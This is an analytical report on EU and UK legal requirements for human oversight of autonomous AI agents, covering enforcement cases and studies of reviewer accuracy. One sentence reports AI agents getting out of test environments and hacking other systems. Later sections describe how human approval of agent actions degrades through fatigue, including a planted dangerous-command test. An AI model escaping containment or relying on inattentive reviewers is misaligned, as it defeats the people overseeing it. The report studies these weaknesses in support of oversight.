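# Legal requirements for human oversight as a limit on autonomous AI agents

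## What EU law requires of human oversight

Human oversight requirements are legal rules that oblige an organisation to ensure that people can supervise, correct or stop an automated system, or that people take certain decisions themselves. An early example is France's 1978 data protection law, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour. The EU generalised that rule in 1995 and carried it into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, added a longer and more technical set of duties.

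Legislators wrote most of these rules with scoring and classification software in mind. An AI agent, by contrast, is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and taking actions with little human direction. On a single instruction, it may read email, run code, query a database and send a payment. Agents appeal to businesses because they can take these steps without waiting for a person. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that oversight can impose significant costs and undermine the main reason for deploying an agent.

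Deferential AI here means AI that leaves consequential decisions to people and accepts correction, override and shutdown. Whether law can keep agents deferential when autonomy is faster and cheaper depends largely on what the rules require. Being able to stop a machine takes far less of a person's time than reviewing its output, and reviewing takes less than deciding the case oneself. EU law requires each of these in some circumstances.

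### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a certain type of regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. With some exceptions, a system is also high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems, but the Act sets conditions for both providers and deployers. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation or person using the system under its authority, except in personal, non-professional use.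 Legislators have postponed the high-risk duties, to December 2027 for Annex III uses, so Article 14 does not bind anyone yet.

The first paragraph of the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". Testing before release is therefore not enough. Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

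Paragraph 3 ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. Providers can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. On its face, the requirement runs against the commercial incentive to give agents more freedom, since a provider that does so must also provide for more oversight.

Paragraph 4 is the core of the article. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

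- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, even when it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

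These are all abilities, so a provider complies by making intervention possible. A high-risk system may act for hours without anyone approving its individual steps, provided that a competent person can follow what it does and stop it. The one exception is in paragraph 5. When a remote biometric identification system (for instance, one that picks a face out of a crowd) produces a match, the deployer may not act on it until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

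In a non-binding guide to the article, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), similarly distinguishes the ability to intervene in every decision cycle from the ability to intervene during the system's life cycle and monitor its operation. It regards the first as impossible or undesirable in many cases. It still wants a human present at some point in the process, and stricter checks and governance where people can oversee less.

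According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use when they have reason to think the system presents a risk. Employers must tell affected workers before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers of Annex III systems must tell people if the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

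Gardhouse and colleagues consider these duties thin, arguing that providers must specify oversight measures but deployers have no clear obligation to implement them. That reading seems to stretch the text. Deployers must use the system according to its instructions, and Article 26(3) leaves them free to organise their resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which suggests that implementation is required. But deployers do have discretion over how they organise oversight, and the article doesn't limit how many agents one person may watch.

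Article 99 of the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for providers and deployers that breach their duties. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

### Whether anyone can oversee an agent this way

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the Act does not need one, because its definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model (a model that can perform a wide range of tasks) already cover them. An agent that counts as high-risk therefore has to meet Article 14 like any other high-risk system. The Commission calls its regulatory thinking about agents "only preliminary".

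Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but they argue that Article 14(4) assumes a form of control that is hard to establish for agents in practice. Overseers must be able to follow the system's behaviour in real time, yet agents can work at superhuman speed and interact with other agents and subagents. An emergency stop that relies on a trigger works only if someone foresaw the trigger. An agent that takes irreversible actions may leave no safe state to return to. A company that builds an agent on another firm's model may also not learn enough about the model to explain the agent's outputs.

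The point about triggers is the weakest of these objections to the legal text. Article 14(4)(e) requires a stop that a person can operate, but it does not require anyone to list in advance the reasons for using it. The person must still notice the problem in time, so the agent's speed matters. The objection about irreversible actions is harder to answer. Stopping an agent that has already wired money to the wrong account may put the software in a "safe state", but it does not recover the customer's money.

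The Commission addresses which rules apply, while its critics address whether anyone can comply with them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance analysis for providers, concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. Read strictly, that would keep such agents off the EU market until someone works out how to control them, and Article 14 would be a real limit on autonomy. But the words "as appropriate and proportionate" also allow a looser reading, in which a provider could argue that it owes only as much oversight as the technology permits.

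Technical standards will settle part of what the EU AI Act requires for human oversight, and the European standards bodies were aiming to finish them in late 2026. Even then, providers will mostly judge their own compliance, since the Act requires an outside assessment only in limited circumstances.

### Decisions that a machine may not take alone

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, however well the system performs. Legal effects include the cancellation of a contract or the refusal of a social benefit. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects.

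A company could try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a token human review. The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, under which human involvement must be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. If an employee rubber-stamps every score that comes up on the screen, the decision is still solely automated. Rijo explains that the authorities also read the article as a prohibition, so it binds a company whether or not anyone complains.

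There are three exceptions. A company may let a machine decide alone when this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Such decisions may use health data, ethnicity and other sensitive categories of data only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. The contract and consent exceptions are attractive to a business that wants to run an agent, because a human has to get involved only after the decision, and only if the customer asks.

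The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, is much more direct. It protects people who work through digital platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. Under Article 10(5), a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contractual relationship, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. This rule applies even if the worker consents. Platforms must also have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, give them the authority to override automated decisions, and protect them from dismissal or discipline for using that authority. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

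An agent that manages couriers could still gather the evidence and recommend a suspension, but it could not lawfully suspend a courier on its own authority, however reliable it was. The directive requires a human to make that decision, though if a manager always followed the agent's recommendations, it would be hard to tell whether the manager agreed with them or was simply deferring to the agent.

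### What a company gains by adding a person

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to fully automated decisions, which gives companies a strong incentive to add a human reviewer. If a lender has someone with real authority examine each case after it is scored and before a refusal is sent, Article 22 no longer applies, and the lender needs neither an exception nor the safeguards that come with one. The rule has then achieved its purpose. A lender whose reviewer approves refusals without examining the cases is still covered, but someone has to discover this, which is difficult because the signed files look much the same as they would after a real review.

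The AI Act appears to offer a similar exemption. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The provider must show that the system does one of four things: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions and does not replace the human assessment without proper human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. An Annex III system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work.

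Adding a reviewer does not satisfy any of these by itself. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose determines its class, and human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems, so it cannot also be the reason for calling a system low-risk. The human's role matters only as evidence that the machine's task is small. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can qualify as procedural. Software that ranks documents or labels them "useful" for the human assessor does not, because this involves a value judgement. Similarly, pointing a benefits officer to the relevant legal provisions can count as preparation, but recommending an outcome in the case cannot.

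Article 6(3) therefore encourages providers to give the machine less to do, which is a better incentive than the one in Article 22. But the exemption is of little use for agents, because the European Commission proposes to assess linked components together and names agentic systems as an example. A provider could not split a hiring agent into narrow modules and claim an exemption for each. Only functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed into the decision would be left out of the joint assessment.

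These guidelines are a draft and will not bind the courts, but the law firm Freshfields expects them to shape market practice and supervision (*EU AI Act Unpacked #32*, 2026). The provider first decides for itself whether its system is exempt. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, a duty that the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) simplified but kept. That regulation is the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 package to simplify EU digital law.

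### Three agents

Suppose a company runs three agents on the same underlying model. One writes software, one screens job applicants and one refuses loans.

The software agent takes a task description, writes and tests the code, and deploys it. In the taxonomy by Nannini and colleagues, it falls under the AI Act's transparency rules, and under the Cyber Resilience Act if its code goes into products with digital elements. Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 ordinarily applies to it, so neither provision requires the company to supervise the agent or review its code.

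The screening agent is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment and selection. It remains so "even if a human makes the final decision" (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). Its overseers must have the five abilities in Article 14(4). The GDPR may also apply, depending largely on how the work is arranged. If the agent ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, nobody has considered the other 480. Their rejection looks solely automated, even though the company can truthfully say that a human makes its hiring decisions.

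The loan agent is high-risk under the AI Act when it evaluates the creditworthiness of individuals, and the GDPR gives automatic refusal of credit as an example of a significant effect. The lender can have a person meaningfully review each refusal before it is issued, or rely on the contract or consent exception and offer human intervention afterwards. It cannot safely treat the score as only an input to the decision, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that a score can itself be the automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it. If the same agent assesses only companies, using only company data, neither set of rules applies.

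Many commercial agents resemble the software agent. Nannini and colleagues place customer service, sales and research agents mainly under transparency, data protection and similar rules, unless they feed into decisions such as those on credit or insurance. But under the draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. A customer who repurposes an ordinary agent for hiring can also take on the provider's duties.

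Companies will often find it hard to tell whether their AI systems count as high-risk under the AI Act. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study by the appliedAI Initiative in which experts examined 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them.

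## The record of enforcement and legislative change

Nobody has enforced Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because its duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, and courts and regulators have had to determine in real cases whether a person or a machine made a decision. They have mostly read the rule strictly, while legislators have been moving toward looser rules.

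### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had not decided anything, since the lender had refused the loan.

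The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also found that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant could then demand an explanation only from the bank, which generally does not know how the agency calculated the score.

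This matters for agents because companies often describe their systems as advisory. An agent that sends recommendations to a loan officer may be taking decisions under Article 22 even though the officer signs every refusal. The Court did not say how much reliance is too much. The rate at which officers agree with the agent is not enough on its own to determine this, because an officer who checks every file carefully will still agree with an accurate system most of the time.

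The second ruling, in case C-203/22, came in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company might instead explain how different personal data would have changed the outcome. If it invokes trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

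A traditional credit model can meet this standard fairly easily, since the lender can raise the applicant's income in the model and see how the result changes. It is harder with an agent that reads documents and reasons through them, because the reasons it writes down may not be what produced the result. In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 after it failed to properly explain automated credit card rejections to customers who asked.

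### The reviewers at Uber

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a group of cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The two earlier cases were about the machine's output, but here the court had to judge the people who were supposed to be checking it.

Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to Uber, its software only flagged suspicious activity, specialist staff then investigated, and two employees had to agree before the company deactivated an account permanently. A lower court accepted this explanation in 2021. The appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than "a purely symbolic act", and it therefore treated the deactivations as solely automated decisions.

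On paper, Uber's procedure looks better than many companies' oversight of AI, but Uber lacked evidence that its staff had made a real contribution in these drivers' cases. A company that relies on people to check an agent's decisions would presumably need similar evidence, such as records of what each reviewer looked at and why they agreed.

In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to explain its use of automated fraud scores and earnings profiles. Both companies had argued that they could withhold information to protect trade secrets, but the court found that withholding it was disproportionate given what was at stake for the drivers. The drivers mainly won information about how the systems had affected them, and the court did not fine either company for weak oversight.

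### The €825 million fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for automated decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026), the case began when 171 French drivers complained to France's regulator through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The AP took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

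The case covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. The AP found that Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, it deactivated the account permanently. Drivers lost their income from Uber for as long as they were locked out. The AP concluded that Uber had broken the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. The AP says Uber has since stopped both violations.

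The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the fine is about 46% of the maximum, based on Uber's 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion. The AP's published summary does not divide the fine between the two violations, so it does not show how much of it was for the missing human review. The only larger GDPR fine is the €1.2 billion that Meta received in 2023 over data transfers to the United States.

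Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company called the fine disproportionate and said it strongly disagreed with the decision, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*. It also said that its current policies include human review, that drivers can contest suspensions, and that it no longer permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. These policies describe what Uber does now, so they do little to answer the findings about 2018 to 2022.

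The AP punished Uber for having no human review, which is much easier to prove than inadequate review. According to Rijo, nobody assessed the cases before the software cut drivers off. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". If Uber had paid staff to look at each case for ten seconds and click "confirm", the AP would have had to find out what the staff saw, whether they could overrule the software and how often they did. The Amsterdam ruling suggests that such a review could still fail the legal test.

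The fine therefore gives companies a strong reason to put a person in the process, but a weaker one to make sure that person does the job well. It also came four years after the conduct ended. A company that expects to earn a lot from automation before any fine might accept that risk, though probably less readily after a fine of this size.

### Delay to the AI Act

The Digital Omnibus on AI has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, including Article 14. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament approved the changes in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. They have been in force since July, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026).

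The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents the postponement as a way to prevent legal uncertainty. The Commission originally proposed a delay of up to 16 months, according to CADE Project's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules*. The Commission argued mainly that the technical standards were late. Without them, a provider would have to design oversight for a hiring agent without knowing what regulators would accept. This concern is reasonable, especially for small companies that cannot afford to redesign a product once the standards arrive.

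In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about the delay, citing the speed of AI development, and asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that trade unions, consumer organisations and civil society groups called the wider Omnibus package the biggest setback for digital fundamental rights.

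The delay could also have a lasting effect, because Article 111 of the AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. A later start date gives companies longer to launch systems that never have to comply with Article 14. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. The exemption may help providers of AI agents less, since they tend to update their products often, but that depends largely on what regulators consider a significant change.

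Legislators left the wording of Article 14 alone. Companies have more time to prepare for the rule, but the rule itself is no weaker.

### Negotiations over Article 22

The other half of the Digital Omnibus, on data rules, would change the GDPR. The Commission proposed rewriting Article 22, now a right with three exceptions, as a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It also wanted the contract exception to apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

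A company can use the contract exception only if automation is "necessary", and data protection authorities do not accept that it is necessary when a less intrusive method would work. A lender that could hire people to assess applications therefore has a weak case for letting an agent decide alone. Under the Commission's wording, the availability of human assessors would no longer count against the lender.

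European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the change would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards (EDRi, 2026). The member states' first draft appeared in February, and EDRi welcomed its apparent removal of the changes to Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026).

In April, the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, brought back a milder version of the Commission's proposal. The Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), says that the new draft keeps the prohibition and leaves the three exceptions unchanged. But it moves the Commission's idea about contracts into recital 38, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the law. In the May draft, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the recital says that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also take it, but should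 use the least intrusive automated method if several are equally effective.

This apparent compromise would give companies much of what the Commission proposed. The article would still contain a right and a prohibition, while the preamble would remove one of the main obstacles to using the contract exception. A court could still read "necessary" narrowly, since the preamble cannot override the article, but a company defending an automated refusal would have a much better argument than it has today.

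The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. The May draft is only a rough guide to the Council's position on Article 22, because member states were still changing their minds on other contested points. In April, for example, the Council dropped from its draft a proposed article on using personal data for AI on the basis of "legitimate interests", but Cornelißen reports that the October text includes one.

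Parliament has not settled its position, and Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027. In June, a joint draft from its civil liberties and industry committees largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In October, however, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart. The existing Article 22 remains in force until Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

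### The UK's more permissive rules

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but in February 2026 it replaced its version of Article 22 with new provisions from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies no longer need to meet one of three narrow exceptions to make most solely automated decisions with significant effects. They can generally rely on the same legal grounds as for other uses of personal data, including their own legitimate interests. The stricter approach now applies mainly to sensitive information such as health data.

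A British lender can therefore let an agent refuse loans without first showing that automation is necessary. It must tell applicants about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision without meaningful human involvement still counts as solely automated, so adding a token reviewer does not change its legal status. That status matters less now that the law allows most automated decisions, so the reform weakens the incentive to add human review before a decision, whether real or token.

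### Enforcement before Article 14 applies

National authorities will do much of the enforcement when the high-risk duties begin. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the Commission proposed also putting it in charge of systems that a company builds on its own model, which would include many agents. The office is small for that job. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, and many of them worked on policy, research and innovation rather than enforcement.

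The Commission is nevertheless preparing to use its existing powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations would rest on the Act's rules for general-purpose models and examine whether developers can contain their agents. They would provide little evidence on whether an employer or a bank gives its staff enough time and authority to overrule an agent.

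The cases under Article 22 are only a partial guide to how Article 14 will work. A court applying Article 22 determines who really took a particular decision, whereas Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that a competent person can understand it and step in. If a bank's staff never used an AI loan agent's excellent override function, the provider might comply with Article 14 while the bank breached Article 22.

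Regulators may also have more trouble discovering breaches of Article 14. The Uber drivers knew that they had lost their accounts, and a human rights organisation helped them complain. An agent with an unreliable stop button may not harm anyone until somebody needs to press it. To catch the defect sooner, authorities will have to test systems themselves or examine the provider's evidence closely, but most cases so far started with a complaint.

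## Studies of whether human reviewers catch errors

An authority checking a company's oversight before anyone complained would need to know whether the reviewers notice the machine's mistakes. Courts have mostly looked at whether a person took a real part in the decision, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied whether taking part helps. Their results are mostly discouraging, though reviewers fail in more than one way and sometimes succeed.

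### Green's critique of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and court papers and sorted them by the kind of human oversight they require. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise officials' discretion to disagree with an algorithm's advice. The other seven require human input to be "meaningful". Later critics build on this survey.

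Green then compared each demand with research on how people use algorithms. A ban on solely automated decisions encourages token review, and a right to human review afterwards helps only people who know about it and can pursue it. People often use discretion poorly. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, frequently overrode algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The "meaningful" standard has problems too, because explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

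The police trusted the machine too much, while the judges overrode its output in the wrong cases. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical might have helped the police but could have made the judges' decisions worse.

Green also argues that oversight rules do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable, which makes them easier to adopt, and by giving their owners someone to blame for errors. In Detroit, for example, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the city's police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

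This second charge doesn't depend on people being poor reviewers, and the evidence on that is mixed. Many of the studies concern predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where the algorithm may well be more accurate than the person checking it. Officials may do better when they have information about the case that the algorithm lacks. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The survey's most damaging finding is that none of the policies required anyone to test, before a system went into use, whether people could oversee it.

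### Experiments on hiring and lending

In a later study by the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game that measured how much of a loan they would repay. The professionals earned more if the applicants they picked did well.

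About a third of the professionals decided alone. The rest saw grades from either a "fair" AI system, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told these participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals in the study were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic, discriminatory one. Those who decided alone favoured women. The fair system removed that bias, and the generic system replaced it with a bias against women, even though participants often rejected the AI's advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm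 aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

The experiment paid participants for finding the best performer, not for avoiding discrimination, so it may understate what motivated overseers could do. But many employers reward staff in much the same way. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. The European Commission's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This conclusion is awkward for Article 14, which mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion.

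People deferred to AI much more in an American experiment. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates to interview, in 1,526 scenarios covering 16 occupations. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control how strongly they favoured white or non-white candidates. With no AI, or a neutral one, participants chose both groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, up to 90% of the time. Previous experience of hiring made no difference.

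Four of the five candidates were about equally qualified, so participants had little reason to reject the AI's choices, and following them did not produce a worse hire. Real shortlists usually give reviewers more grounds for choosing between candidates. But discrimination often consists of choices that are each defensible, with a pattern that appears only across many shortlists, so someone who reviews one shortlist at a time will find it hard to see. Human review of AI hiring decisions is also common. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the study's lead author, Kyra Wilson, cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review.

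Wilson and colleagues found that it helped to give participants an implicit association test first. This timed sorting exercise measures unconscious associations, here between race and social status. Participants who took it were 13% more likely to select candidates who went against the stereotype for the job. The experiment measured their choices soon after the test, so it doesn't show whether the effect would last through months of routine screening.

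Routine use of an AI system may contribute to reviewers missing its errors. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments in which people came to rely on AI that gave them direct answers, then missed even obvious errors when it started getting things wrong. The article is an opinion piece and gives no sample or effect sizes, so it is weak evidence on its own. If it is right, how well reviewers catch errors in their first week with a system is a poor guide to how well they will catch them over the first year.

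### What an override rate can show

The easiest measure of reviewers is how often they override the machine. According to some official guidance that Green surveyed, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the machine too often. But a low override rate may only mean that the machine is accurate.

How often a reviewer overrides an agent doesn't show how well the reviewer catches errors. Suppose a loan agent makes 2 mistakes in every 100 cases. A careful reviewer who finds both overrides the agent 2% of the time. A reviewer who overrides two cases at random without opening a file has the same rate, but will almost certainly miss both mistakes. A high rate doesn't prove that review is good either, as the American judges show. Telling good reviewers from bad ones requires knowing which decisions were wrong.

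That information is missing from one of the most detailed studies of how people review agents' work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed changes that coding agents had submitted to public software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. They approved 27.9% of the agents' changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, when they also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period.

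Yu and colleagues think that habit explains the rise in approval rates better than well-founded trust does, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But better code would also attract fewer comments, the agents received updates during the study, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. They tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of time and found that experience mattered more, but this is difficult to do convincingly because both increase together for any one reviewer. Even at the end of the study, reviewers were approving fewer than half of the changes, so they were far from approving everything.

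### A test with planted errors

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by planting an error. Anthropic did this with Claude Code, its coding agent, which traditionally asked users to approve commands before running them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with the agent. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the command shown for approval with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval requests.

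Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was explaining why it would replace most approval requests with an automated check. The testers were working in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. Some of the decline might have occurred because hasty testers were more likely to reach 50 requests. Still, people would have to be nearly four times as careful with their own files to catch even half of the dangerous commands.

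In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so this figure alone would prove little, but together with the results of the test with planted commands, it suggests that many users aren't reading what they approve. When the agent presents a plan for a whole task, however, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of them may just have changed their minds about what they wanted, but people still seem more willing to exercise judgement over a plan than over a command late in a long series.

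### How people supervise agents in practice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) supports the same conclusion with interviews of 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. These developers did much of their supervision before the agent started, by restricting what it could do and working out a plan with it. They also watched it run and reviewed the result. To save time, they used shortcuts such as treating code as correct if it passed its tests, although tests can miss faults. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. The interviews did not measure how many errors get through, and less experienced users may well do worse.

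Anthropic's usage data from before the change of default show Claude Code users moving away from approving each step as they gain experience. New users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to the copy of Anthropic's findings in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

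Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every action to stepping in when needed. The Decoder is more skeptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Users who no longer approve each command have fewer other ways to correct the agent, so one would expect some rise in interruptions anyway. The data do not show whether people interrupted at the right moments. But these users can still stop the agent, as Article 14 would require for a high-risk system.

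### Fatigue and loss of skill

People who have to approve many actions in a row stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Reviewers might recover from this with rest, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents also does slower and more lasting damage. Their position paper draws on existing research and reports no new experiment.

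The person supervising an agent is usually also its user. That person wants the task finished, and plans, tool calls and intermediate results arrive faster than anyone can read them, so approving by habit is easier than checking. The agent also does the work that used to keep the person in practice, so over time the person becomes less able to recognise a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasion when it fails.

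Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, agents could learn to produce more of it, which would further weaken later reviews.

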